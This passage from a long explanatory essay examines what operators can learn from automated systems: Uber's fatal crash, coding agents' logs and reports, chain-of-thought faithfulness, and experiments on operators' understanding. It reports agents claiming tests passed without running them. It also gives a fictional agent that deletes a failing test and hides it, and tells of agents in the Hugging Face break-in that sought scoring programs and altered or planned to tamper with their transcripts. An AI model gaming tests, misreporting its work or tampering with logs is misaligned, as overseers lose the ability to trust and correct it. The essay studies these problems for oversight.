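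A more serious problem is that the new plan relies on the same model of the world as the old one. Suppose someone had asked Uber's software, three seconds before the crash, why it was not braking. A plan that forced it to brake would have shown a slower trip with no benefit, because the software predicted that the woman would not be in the car's path. The answer would have described the software's reasoning accurately, even though the prediction was wrong. It would help an investigator only if it also listed the objects and predicted paths used to compare the two plans.

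The method also cannot show how the planner reached its original plan, as Krarup and colleagues note. A high cost for braking does not prove that the planner evaluated braking and rejected it, because the planner may never have generated that option. Replanning also will not reveal a braking delay or a switched-off component that is not part of the planning model. An investigator should therefore use the log to establish which kind of omission occurred, and replanning to judge whether the missing action would have been better by the planner's own criteria.

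### Deciding which omissions to announce

An autonomous system decides against many actions every minute and is nearly always right. Suppose a car decides not to brake for 30 nearby objects a minute and is wrong about one in 20,000. If it announced every such decision, the operator would hear 11 hours of messages for each one that mattered and would stop listening long before then. A system that reports nothing avoids this overload but gives the operator no help when it makes a mistake.

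How much a message burdens the operator depends on how often the situation arises and whether the operator has to stop and attend to the message. Functions rarely switch off or go outside their limits, and they do so at a definite moment, so a sound and a lasting light are easy to justify.

The system should also sound an alert as soon as an emergency action is blocked. Uber's concern about false detections was a reason to delay braking, because braking hard unnecessarily is dangerous, but it was a much weaker reason not to alert the operator, because an unnecessary chime does little harm. Frequent false alerts would teach operators to ignore the sound, but in that case the emergency detector itself needs improvement. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, though this is limited evidence because by then it was testing its cars at no more than 25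 mph on a one-mile loop.

Discounted objects are the difficult case. A sound for each would be intolerable, but a box on the windscreen takes less of the driver's attention. A designer could reserve the sound for objects near the car's path whose label keeps changing. In Tempe the label had changed twice by 4.2 seconds before impact, early enough for an operator to look up and brake. A single crash is not enough to estimate how often this rule would produce needless alerts, but a developer can replay recordings of earlier drives, count the alerts per hour, and adjust the rule before operators use it.

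The system can usually wait until the operator asks before it reports options that the planner considered and rejected. But the software cannot send a message about an object it has not detected, whatever rules the designers choose. The operator has to compare the display with the road to discover that the software missed the object, which is why Uber's later cars carried a second person and a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

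## Software agents that write their own account

The tablet in Uber's test car could show the operator only what engineers had programmed it to show. A software agent built on a language model, which generates text, can write a fluent account of its own work. The operator no longer depends on a designer for an explanation, but must check whether it is true.

Suppose, as a fictional example, that a programmer asks a coding agent to replace the software package that produces a company's PDF invoices. The candidates are packages A and B. The programmer is the operator, and the agent works in a loop:

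1. A controlling program assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at that moment.
2. The model writes reasoning text, which researchers call a chain of thought, and then a tool call, which is a request to do something such as open a file or run a command.
3. The controlling program carries out the request, records it in a log and adds the result to the context.
4. The loop repeats until the model writes a final report instead of another tool call.

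| Part | Example | What the operator typically sees |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The programmer's request, plus standing rules from the agent's maker | The request, but rarely the standing rules |
| Retrieved documents | An old page on the company wiki that recommends A | The page's title, if anything |
| Memory | A note from an earlier session: "The team likes package A" | Nothing, unless the operator looks for it |
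| Tool results | The output of the company's software tests | A shortened version |
| Reasoning text | A comparison of A and B | A summary, or nothing |
| Actions | Installing A and editing the invoice code | A long list that few people read to the end |
| Final report | "I replaced the old package with A." | All of it |

Even a complete log of the context would not show why the agent chose A. The model computes each word from the whole context, so the log shows that the wiki page and the memory note were both there, but not whether either made a difference. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' work, recommends recording which tool the agent chose, where the inputs to the call came from, what the tool returned and how that affected later steps. The effect on later steps is the hardest to record. If the agent copies a file name from a document into a command,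 a program can match the two, but if a document leads the agent to prefer A, there is no copied text to match.

The same model that chose the actions also writes the final report, so the report does not reliably fill this gap. Engineers could look up the rule that made flight 1951's display show "RETARD", but no comparable rule makes an agent's report agree with its log.

A language model's account of how it reached an answer can differ from how it actually did so. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers traced the internal values of one such model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. The model partly relied on a memorised pattern for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. When asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

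### What the final report leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' stated plans, action logs and final reports. They analysed 355,942 tool calls from 5,851 sessions that programmers had recorded in their own projects. About 83 per cent of the sessions came from one product, Claude Code. A language model extracted the planned steps and the claims from the agents' prose, and the researchers sorted everything into six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands.

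The first measure, omission, is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. It averaged 0.906, so about one action in eleven was matched to a claim. This figure overstates how much the reports left out, because the method matched each claim to at most one action. A sentence such as "I updated the invoice files" counts as one claim even if it covers a dozen edits. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, so even if all four were accurate, omission would be 1 − 4/59, or 0.93.

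The researchers also gave a language model each report alone and asked it to list the actions the report implied. They scored the lists against the logs on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.20, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. Brevity limits this score too, since a list of four correct actions from a log of 59 would score 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or 0.13.

Both numbers show that nobody can reconstruct a session from its report, but neither shows whether a report left out 50 harmless file reads or a deletion. An incomplete report is also a weak warning sign, because the omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the programmer later changed or removed the agent's code.

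Agents also abandoned an average of 27.7 per cent of their planned steps in the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan. This figure could be too high, because about a fifth of the extracted steps in a sample the researchers checked by hand were not in the agent's text, and such steps may have been counted as abandoned. It could also be too low, because the six types are so broad that a planned test run counts as done if the agent ran any command at all.

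An agent may abandon a planned step for a good reason, such as opening a file and finding that it needs no change. Departing from the plan did not make the programmer more likely to correct the code later. It matters more whether the agent reports the change. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further agents departed from their plans, the more their reports resembled the plan instead of the log. Part of this pattern follows from the arithmetic. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the report cannot match the plan better than it matches the log. When agents depart widely from their plans, the arithmetic does not force their reports to match the plan better, so the many reports in that group that did are better evidence.

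The clearest examples come from 99 claims that the researchers compared with the logs by hand. One agent reported that all tests passed, but it had searched the text of the test files without running them. Another claimed to have sent its changes to the shared copy of the project, but its log ended with a command that only displays their status. Many of the unsupported claims described results that the agent had taken no action to produce or confirm.

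A second language model checked such claims poorly, accepting 66 of the 99 when the human checker accepted 36. The researchers chose the sample to include different kinds of verdict, so these figures do not show how often agents' claims are true in general.

### Whether reasoning text names what changed the answer

An operator who distrusts the final report will often find little reasoning text to read. In the same study, only 11.5 per cent of sessions contained separate reasoning text, and its typical length was 40 characters, probably because the products had shortened it.

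Researchers usually test reasoning text by inserting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say C. Then they ask again with an added line such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". If the model switches to A, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether the reasoning text acknowledges this.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the best-known results in 2025, using six kinds of hint. According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only 25 per cent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Models that had learned in training to exploit hints for a reward mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

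Young gave the same kinds of hint to 12 newer models that anyone can download, and their rates of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. In a rough keyword count, acknowledgments appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so an operator who sees only the answer would miss most of them.

*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a later post about an experiment by Redwood Research's automated research software, covers thirty models, including recent commercial ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints fairly often and rarely mentioned them. However, only a summary of these models' reasoning is visible, so the full text may have mentioned hints that the summary left out. The result also depends on which model judges the reasoning. An older Claude model found significantly fewer acknowledgments than a newer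 one in the same reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. Percentages from different experiments are therefore hard to compare.

An agent may be influenced by an email or file it opened rather than by the operator's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested this on 15 models. They asked about contested issues, such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and included signs of the user's preference. They placed the same text either in the user's message or in a tool result.

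All 15 models were less likely to record a decision to follow the preference when it came from a tool than when it was in the user's message. The share of answers that followed the preference without any such record was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when it came from a tool.

Telling the models to name their sources did not reliably help. In seven models, it narrowed the difference between how open the reasoning text was about tool results and about user messages, but in four it widened that difference. In four of the seven, the difference narrowed mainly because the reasoning text became less open about the user's messages. The experiment used a single prepared tool call, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a long session with many documents.

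### Evidence that reasoning text is still useful

An account that fails to mention a hint may still be accurate in the rest of its reasoning. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests mistake incomplete accounts for unfaithful ones, since a short text cannot list everything that happened inside a network. When they let models generate more text, mentions of the hint rose to as much as 90 per cent in some settings. They also found that a hint can change the answer by changing the reasoning text, even when the text never mentions it.

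METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, objected that the hints were too easy. A model can use "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect its reasoning to mention the hint. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR attached clues to mathematics problems that the models could not otherwise solve. Some clues, such as a riddle inside an email, had to be worked out first.

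METR examined 21,272 runs in which the models needed written reasoning to understand the clue. It found three in which the reasoning might have left out both the main steps and any mention of the clue. A second model, given the reasoning but not the clue, detected the use of a clue 99.3 per cent of the time and raised a false alarm in 3.8 per cent of the runs without one.

The false alarms would matter more in ordinary work. If an agent behaved improperly in 10 of 10,000 tasks, a detector with these error rates would probably catch all 10 but would also flag about 380 harmless tasks. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and it tested models from 2025 or earlier.

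An agent's written account gives operators some evidence of why it acts. In one task described in *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), the agent's actions followed its written reasoning, and reasoning afresh at each step prevented far more errors than keeping old notes. The agents in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) also carried out their stated decisions, but those decisions did not always follow from the preceding reasoning. An operator may therefore be able to predict an agent's next action from its stated decision, even when the reasoning given for that decision explains it poorly.

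### GPT-6 Astra and the Hugging Face investigation

Reasoning text may be becoming less informative in the most capable models. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, OpenAI reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its reasoning text was less likely to include information that would reveal misbehaviour. Astra also has more control over its reasoning text.

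OpenAI pointed out that the evidence came largely from tests in which it had told Astra to avoid detection, and that the model was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as its predecessor for more serious misbehaviour. This is reassuring only if the flags did not depend on reasoning text, because less revealing text would also produce fewer flags. The model's system card, a longer technical document, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. As quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the card covers tests with and without pressure to avoid detection. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways of auditing models that do not rely solely on their reasoning text.

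Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a related concern about looped Transformers, a design that lets a model repeat internal calculations without writing them out. Several safety experts feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra harder to monitor.

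In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why, and had to rely on the agents' reasoning text. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings from about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning text and from the messages the agents had sent each other.

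They established that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. They also learned much about the agents' stated reasons. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the program that would score their work, and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task. They would have learned much less from the commands alone, because a command to copy a file can look the same whatever the agent is looking for in it.

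The investigators could not confirm that these stated reasons caused the behaviour. They had no access to the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, so they could not remove a suspected cause and see whether the agents still joined. Their work did not cover how the behaviour had developed during training.

Many transcripts also ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), far too much for the investigators to read, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation. Its analysis contained errors and often took the point of view of the agent it described. The investigators did not have time to check its count of the agents' reasons in detail.

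Most transcripts were missing small parts, and about 7 per cent contained tool records that the agents had altered. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious alterations but could not rule out subtler ones.

### How much weight reasoning text can bear

Barez and colleagues argue that reasoning text does not suffice as an explanation unless someone verifies it by other means. They estimate that about 22 per cent of 1,000 recent papers on the technique treated the text as a true account of the model's computation and built a method or a safety argument on that assumption. Among papers on autonomous systems, 14 of 37 did so. METR replies that the text can reveal what an operator needs to know without being a full account. The positions are closer than they seem, since Barez and colleagues would continue to use reasoning text for monitoring, and METR warns against taking it at face value.

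The practical disagreement is about how much reasoning text that contains nothing suspicious should reassure operators. Suppose the memory note about package A sways the agent in half of its decisions, and the agent never mentions the note in the other half. If the agent acknowledges the influence 25 per cent of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with hints, silence lowers the chance that the note mattered only from 50 to 43 per cent. At a rate of 90 per cent, silence lowers it to 9 per cent. Operators seldom know the rate for their own agent and task. An explicit admission is much more informative, because a model is unlikely to invent one.

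Results from Gema and colleagues support relying on other evidence. They asked GPT-5.6-Luna, another language model, to detect answers that followed a user's preference. Given one answer that did and one that did not, it would have picked the right one about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the preference had come from a tool result, adding the reasoning text to the answer did not detectably improve detection. A weaker model improved slightly with the reasoning text, so the benefit depends partly on which model reads the text.

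Logs and outside checks have limits too. A log can prove that an agent deleted a file, and a test can prove that the program no longer works, but neither shows why the agent thought the deletion was a good idea. Logs also count as independent evidence only if the agent cannot change them. In the Hugging Face case, at least a fifth of the agents wrote in their reasoning text about wanting to tamper with their transcripts, which helped reveal this weakness.

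The log gives an operator the best evidence of what the agent did, and running a fresh test is the best way to check whether the result works. The agent's reasoning text is most useful for suggesting explanations of why it acted, which the operator can then check by experiment.

### Reading an agent's report

Suppose the agent in the invoice example planned to compare A and B, install the better one, update the code and run the tests. It then reported: "I replaced the old package with A because it has better documentation. All tests pass. I did not change the customer database." The programmer can check this in four steps:

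1. Divide the report into separate claims about actions, results, things the agent did not do, and reasons.
2. Match each claimed action to a tool call, and make sure that the call succeeded. For a claimed result, find the action that confirmed it and check that nothing relevant changed afterwards. For something the agent says it did not do, search the whole log.
3. Look for planned steps that are missing from the log, and for logged actions that are missing from the report. Start with actions that are hard to undo. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only 0.3 per cent of actions were of this kind, or about one for every five sessions, so this takes little time.
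4. To test a reason, restore a copy of the project and the context from just before the decision. Remove the suspected input and run the agent again several times, then do the same with the input in place.

| Claim | What the log contains | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| "I replaced the old package with A." | A successful installation of A and edits to two files | Supported |
| "All tests pass." | One test run with one failure, after which the agent deleted the failed test | False when the tests last ran, and the report hides the deletion |
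| "I did not change the customer database." | No command that involves the database | Supported, if the log is complete |
| "A has better documentation." | The agent opened the documentation for A but not for B | Doubtful, and the planned comparison is missing |

An interface could help by placing the plan, the log and the report side by side and marking every claimed result that no action confirmed. The programmer should still restore the deleted test and run the tests again.

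The programmer cannot tell from the log whether the claim about documentation is true, because the model may have learned about B during training. The programmer suspects that the memory note influenced the choice, so the fourth step applies. Suppose the agent chooses A in 9 of 10 runs with the note and in 2 of 10 without it. If the note made no difference, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments. The note therefore almost certainly influenced the choice, although the agent left it out of its report.

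As with the traffic cone, a single run each way would have proved little. In the thirty-model experiment, models had five attempts without a hint at the questions they had first got wrong, and they answered about 41 per cent of those questions correctly at least once. The programmer also has to make sure the agent cannot find the note in another file and, if removing the note makes no difference, has to remove the old wiki page too.

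## Testing whether operators understand the system

A programmer can test whether an agent's explanation was true by rerunning the agent without a suspected input. Testing whether someone understood the explanation requires an experiment on people, because operators may never read a true explanation on their screens, or may read it and draw the wrong conclusion.

Asking operators whether they understand the system is the easiest test, but operators who misunderstand it may still say yes, as the safety driver who blamed the traffic cone probably would have.

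### The measures and what they miss

| Measure | What the tester does | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Questions during a freeze (SAGAT) | Stops a simulation without warning and compares the operator's answers with the facts | The operator may know the facts but not act on them. |
| Prediction | Asks what the system will do next | Guessing works if the system nearly always does the same thing. |
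| Correct acceptance and correct rejection | Mixes good and bad advice and counts how often the operator accepts the good and rejects the bad | The operator may be right for the wrong reason. |
| Takeover time | Creates a failure and times the response | A fast reaction may require no understanding. |
| Workload scale (NASA-TLX) | Asks for ratings of mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration | The work may feel easy because the operator has stopped checking. |
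| Self-rated awareness or understanding (SART) | Asks operators how well they followed the situation | Confident operators may be wrong. |

In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), a tester stops a simulation and asks the operator questions about the situation. The questions have to cover the machine as well as its surroundings. Before the crash of flight 1951, asking 737 pilots which altimeter the autothrottle was using would have exposed an omission in Boeing's manuals, while asking for their height would have taught a tester little. The method partly tests memory, since an operator who could find the speed on a screen in a second may not remember it once the simulation stops. A tester also cannot freeze a real ship or usefully interrupt an emergency that lasts ten seconds.

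In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate how demanding the situation was, how much attention they had available and how well they understood the situation. The overall score is understanding plus available attention, minus demand. A display can therefore raise the score by giving operators less to look at.

That may have happened in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026). Eighteen people monitored a simulated car or drone while other vehicles converged on it. In some trials the screens were off, and a vest vibrated to show where each hazard was. For the drone, the average SART score was 21.5 with the vest alone and 16.0 with the screens alone. The vest gave useful directions, so awareness may really have improved, but the listed outcomes are all ratings. Participants also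 reported how many hazards there were and where they came from, and the accuracy of those reports would be better evidence.

The same paper cites a comparison in which SAGAT scores matched what people knew, while SART scores were closer to how confident they felt. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, a more transparent display improved SAGAT scores and left SART scores unchanged, so a tester who used only one of them would have found an improvement with SAGAT and none with SART.

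Asking operators to predict what the system will do next comes closest to testing their mental model, which none of the five experiments in Bhaskara's review measured directly. If an uncrewed ship holds its course at 95 of 100 pauses, an operator who always answers "hold course" will score 95 per cent without understanding the system. It helps to take half the pauses from moments just before the system does something else, as the CW-Net studies did by including surprising events. It also helps to ask what would happen if one fact were different, such as "Would the ship still turn if the ferry were not there?"

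Takeover time is the least informative measure of whether operators understand a system. The first officer of flight 1951 probably reacted to the stall warning almost at once, without knowing what the autothrottle was doing. Zhang and colleagues describe a more informative method for ships, which combines follow-up interviews with logs of when, why and how operators switched to manual control.

### Telling good advice from bad

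Testers have to measure both how often operators accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice, because an operator can score perfectly on one measure by accepting everything or on the other by rejecting everything. Testers can use signal-detection theory to measure how well an operator tells good advice from bad, separately from the operator's general tendency to accept advice.

Suppose, with fictional numbers, that designers add reasons to the screen on which an operator accepts or rejects a ship's proposed turns:

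| Result | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposals accepted (H) | 80% | 90% |
| Bad proposals accepted (F) | 40% | 57% |
| Trust, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Discrimination is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the percentage of good proposals an operator accepts and F is the percentage of bad ones. The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. An operator who accepted good and bad proposals equally often would score 0. Here d′ is about 1.1 both without reasons (0.84 − (−0.25)) and with them (1.28 − 0.18). The reasons in this example made operators trust the system more and accept more proposals, both good and bad, but did not help them tell a good turn from a dangerous one.

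A count of correct decisions can hide this. If 10 of every 100 proposals are bad, operators who are not shown the system's reasons accept 72 good proposals and reject 6 bad ones, so they are right 78 times. With reasons, they are right about 85 times, although they accept nearly 6 bad proposals instead of 4. If half the proposals in the test were bad, the same operators would be right 70 per cent of the time without reasons and 66.5 per cent with them. A vendor could make this display look helpful or harmful by choosing how many bad proposals to include in the test.

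*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) reports broadly similar results from 126 people who had to find the one hostile ship among six by moving their own ship and watching how the others responded. Software highlighted the likeliest suspect and was right 87 per cent of the time. Half the participants also saw a reason, such as a message that ship 2 had shadowed them for 13 of the last 15 moves. Those who saw reasons trusted the software more, at 5.49 against 5.03 out of 7, but were not detectably more accurate. They followed the software in 74 per cent of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 68 per cent for those without reasons. That difference could easily be chance, so the experiment does not show that reasons did harm.

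Participants seem to have read the messages, because they paused longer when the first one appeared. Patton and colleagues suggest that remembering six ships' movements left participants little capacity to use the reasons. They also found that people who chose the right ship identified its behaviour correctly about 93 per cent of the time with or without reasons, so the message may have added little to what they could already see. And because the software chose its suspect by counting moves, it gave the same kind of evidence for a wrong suspect as for a right one.

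Mercado and colleagues (2016) obtained a much better result with software that recommended one of two plans for uncrewed military vehicles. The percentages below come from Bhaskara's review. Those in the first row were calculated by subtracting the reported gains, and the last column is approximate because it applies the formula above to group averages.

| What the screen showed | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ |
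|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | 76% | 55% | 0.8 |
| The plan and its reasons | 87% | 67% | 1.6 |
| The plan, its reasons and their uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 2.1 |

Showing operators the reasons for a recommendation raised correct acceptance by 11 percentage points and correct rejection by 12. Adding information about uncertainty raised them by another 2 and 14 points, so it mainly helped people reject bad plans. Decision time and workload did not change detectably. The supporting information on these screens was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, so the experiment cannot show how operators cope when the reasons are false too.

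### How strong the evidence is overall

Van de Merwe and colleagues found a generally favourable but uneven effect in their 17 studies. They sorted them by what participants had to do:

| Participants' task | Studies | Effect of more transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the system's proposals | 6 | Better decisions in most of the studies that measured them, and no rise in workload, but mixed effects on speed |
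| Supervise and step in | 5 | Mostly better awareness and performance, with exceptions |
| Watch only | 6 | Unclear, because few of these studies measured performance |

The studies disagree partly because they gave participants different tasks. A person choosing between two plans can immediately use the system's reasons, but a person who only watches has no decision to make with them. Only five of the 17 studies measured awareness, workload and performance together, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

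The National Academies committee describes another review, by Wickens and colleagues, of 15 studies. It found significant support for transparency as a remedy for the problems that arise when operators lose track of what automation is doing. The two reviews may include some of the same experiments, so they may not be independent.

Researchers who pooled study results statistically have reached different conclusions. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, found a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, according to the summary in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025). Transparency also improved situation awareness and made people depend more on the automation. This greater dependence is a reason for caution about the gain in accuracy, because when most of the advice in a test is correct,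 people who simply accept it more often will make more correct decisions.

In research at the University of Toronto, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. This does not show that transparency has no effect, since ten experiments with different tasks and displays can leave the average too uncertain to distinguish a useful benefit from none. An average is also of limited use to a buyer, who needs to know whether a particular screen helps a particular group of operators.

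Newer experiments have not settled the disagreement. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a more transparent display helped people accept correct advice and distinguish it from wrong advice, while speeding up their decisions and reducing their workload. Telling them whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident did not improve accuracy. In Mercado's experiment, by contrast, the uncertainty concerned specific facts, such as the effect of fog on a vehicle's speed. Participants can check a doubt about fog against other information, but a general label only lets them adjust how much they trust the software. That may explain the difference, though nobody has compared the two formats in these tasks.

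In a prediction task reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people who could see how a model worked made somewhat smaller errors than people who could not, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Control over the model's predictions had a larger effect on error. Participants who could change the predictions freely had an average error of 100, compared with 128 for those who could not change them at all.

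### Students and professionals

Twelve of the 17 studies in van de Merwe and colleagues' review used students or other people without experience of the job. Only four used people with relevant expertise, who were nuclear operators in one study, airline pilots in another and ordinary drivers in the other two. Novices may gain more from an explanation because they know less, or gain less because they cannot tell when it is wrong.

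*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares how the general public and cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point responded to advice from decision-support software. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. The cadets' background did not appear to help them as much in following correct advice, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

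These percentages are shares of all trials, not just those with wrong advice, so they depend on both how often the software was wrong and how people behaved. Calculating d′ from them requires the software's error rate. In the harder rounds, people also could not check the advice by eye because a feature was obscured. A tester should score these cases separately, since rejecting advice that nobody could check shows caution or distrust rather than understanding.

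In research reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues, airline pilots used a program that recommended where to divert aircraft that could not land at their planned destinations. The pilots checked the recommendations less when the program was more transparent. They may have needed fewer checks because the screen already showed what they needed to know, or they may have relied on the program too much. To tell which, researchers would have to plant errors in the recommendations and see whether pilots catch them.

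### Overload and the placement of information

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. They provide some of the most relevant evidence for control rooms, and van de Merwe and colleagues summarise the results.

In the first two experiments, licensed operators ran the plant while automation controlled individual components. The more transparent design showed the automation's activity next to those components, and added separate displays for detail and some spoken messages. With this design, operators responded faster to faults, noticed more deviations, completed more of their goals and found the task less complex. In the second experiment, operators rated their own awareness higher when the messages included the cause of an equipment failure as well as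 what had failed.

In the third experiment, a single automated agent started up the whole plant from cold while operators monitored it. Two extra displays listed what the agent had done, was doing and would do next. Operators' awareness, workload and success in reaching their goals did not change detectably, but the operators noticed fewer deviations in the plant and made fewer checks. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators could not watch both the plant and the agent, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant.

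This is a good reason to put information about the automation where operators already look. It does not prove that placement caused the harm, because the third experiment also changed the kind of automation and the operators' task, and the first two included some separate displays. To isolate the effect of placement, researchers would have to show the same facts about the same agent in both positions.

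Too much text can overload operators even on one screen. In an experiment where participants had to keep a robot on its track, longer messages raised workload without improving awareness or performance. Ratings of physical demand accounted for most of the increase, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading. A higher workload score does not always mean that a display has failed. The National Academies committee cites a study by Kunze and colleagues in which showing a system's uncertainty increased workload but improved takeovers.

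Adding information can also stop helping before people feel overloaded. Selkowitz and colleagues used SAGAT to test people monitoring a robot that accompanied soldiers. According to Bhaskara, showing predicted outcomes improved their understanding of the robot's reasons and of what would happen next. When the screen also showed uncertainty, their scores were no longer reliably better than with the simpler screens, although workload ratings did not differ. In Wright and colleagues' experiment with the hour-old fog report, showing only the reasons for the advice made people accept wrong advice less often, but adding the report's age cancelled that benefit. Neither display changed how often people rejected correct advice.

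### Over-reliance on reliable systems

Operators have less reason to check a system that is nearly always right. As automation becomes more reliable, its supervisor becomes less likely to notice critical information and step in effectively, which Van de Merwe and colleagues call the automation conundrum. A display that exposes mistakes might solve this, but only if operators keep looking at it.

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested the idea with 193 students and local residents. Each participant made 120 choices between two uncrewed vehicles, with software recommending one. The software's information was accurate in 65 per cent of the choices for half the participants and in 90 per cent for the others. A simpler display showed the software's final scores for each vehicle. A fuller one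 also charted which hazards the software had counted and how much each had changed the score. If the software had left out a hazard, the hazard's symbol was missing from the chart, so a participant could find the omission by comparing the chart with the map.

Participants could also be right for the wrong reason, because the software sometimes miscalculated but still recommended the better vehicle. In those cases, the researchers counted an acceptance as correct only if the participant also reported that the information was inaccurate.

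By that strict standard, correct acceptances rose from 88 per cent with the simpler display to 94 per cent with the fuller one. Correct decisions took 13.5 seconds instead of 18, and workload fell from 57.6 to 53.0 out of 100. The fuller display also removed the tendency to reject good advice from the less reliable software, but it did not help people to reject bad advice. When the software was 90 per cent reliable, participants rejected 65 per cent of its wrong recommendations with the fuller display and 67 per cent with the simpler one. Measuring only speed, workload and correct acceptances would not have shown that participants failed to reject about a third of the wrong recommendations.

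With the fuller display, participants who had the less reliable software rejected 76 per cent of wrong recommendations, compared with 65 per cent for those who had the more reliable software. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that participants checked the display less when the software was usually right. The evidence for this is modest, because they did not track eye movements and a test of whether the effect of reliability differed between the two displays was not significant (p = 0.12). Participants with the more reliable software also saw at most 12 wrong recommendations each, so their rejection rates are based on few cases.

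In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, a more transparent display improved participants' accuracy, but reminders to take their time and check the display did not. The software gave these reminders when participants' trust was inappropriate. The display also raised trust, but as the driving simulator with silent failures showed, higher trust does not justify approving a display unless operators also catch more errors.

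### The argument from tested reliability

Critics of transparency can argue that nobody has to understand a system that has passed enough tests. Doctors used aspirin for about seventy years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain. Tests measure the outcome people care about, whereas an explanation may be false, and even a true one may not improve decisions. Operators can also make a good system worse. In Patton's experiment, the software alone was right 87 per cent of the time, and people using it were right 75 per cent. A company might also save more lives by spending money on better sensors instead of a better screen.

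This argument is strong when the tests resemble later use and no one relies on the operator to step in. The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system acts too late for a pilot to review why it is acting, so people have to judge its safety by testing it.

A system's test record covers only the conditions it was tested in. Suppose a ship's collision-avoidance system completes 3,000 voyages without a failure. If later voyages are like those, there is 95 per cent confidence that it will fail on fewer than about one in 1,000. But a new ferry route or a software update could create a situation the tests never included. If that situation arises on 1 per cent of voyages and the system fails in a fifth of those cases, it will fail on one voyage in 500. Nobody could foresee this from the test record, but an operator who knows that the software is designed on the assumption that ferries hold their course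 might recognise the danger.

A test record may also depend on who monitored the system. When Boeing reviewed the autothrottle incidents of 2004, it counted on pilots to notice and intervene. Test operators who expect faults may catch many that ordinary operators would miss after months without problems. The failure rate would then rise once ordinary operators took over, even though the software had not changed.

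A developer can still rely on tested reliability, but has to count every failure that a test operator prevented as a failure of the system. If the system is safe enough by that measure, operators may not need to understand it to keep it safe. Otherwise, its safety depends on operators recognising when to intervene, and the developer has to test whether they can.

This evidence does not show that a transparent display will solve the problem. The results from Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people may stop checking even a clear display.

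### A test plan

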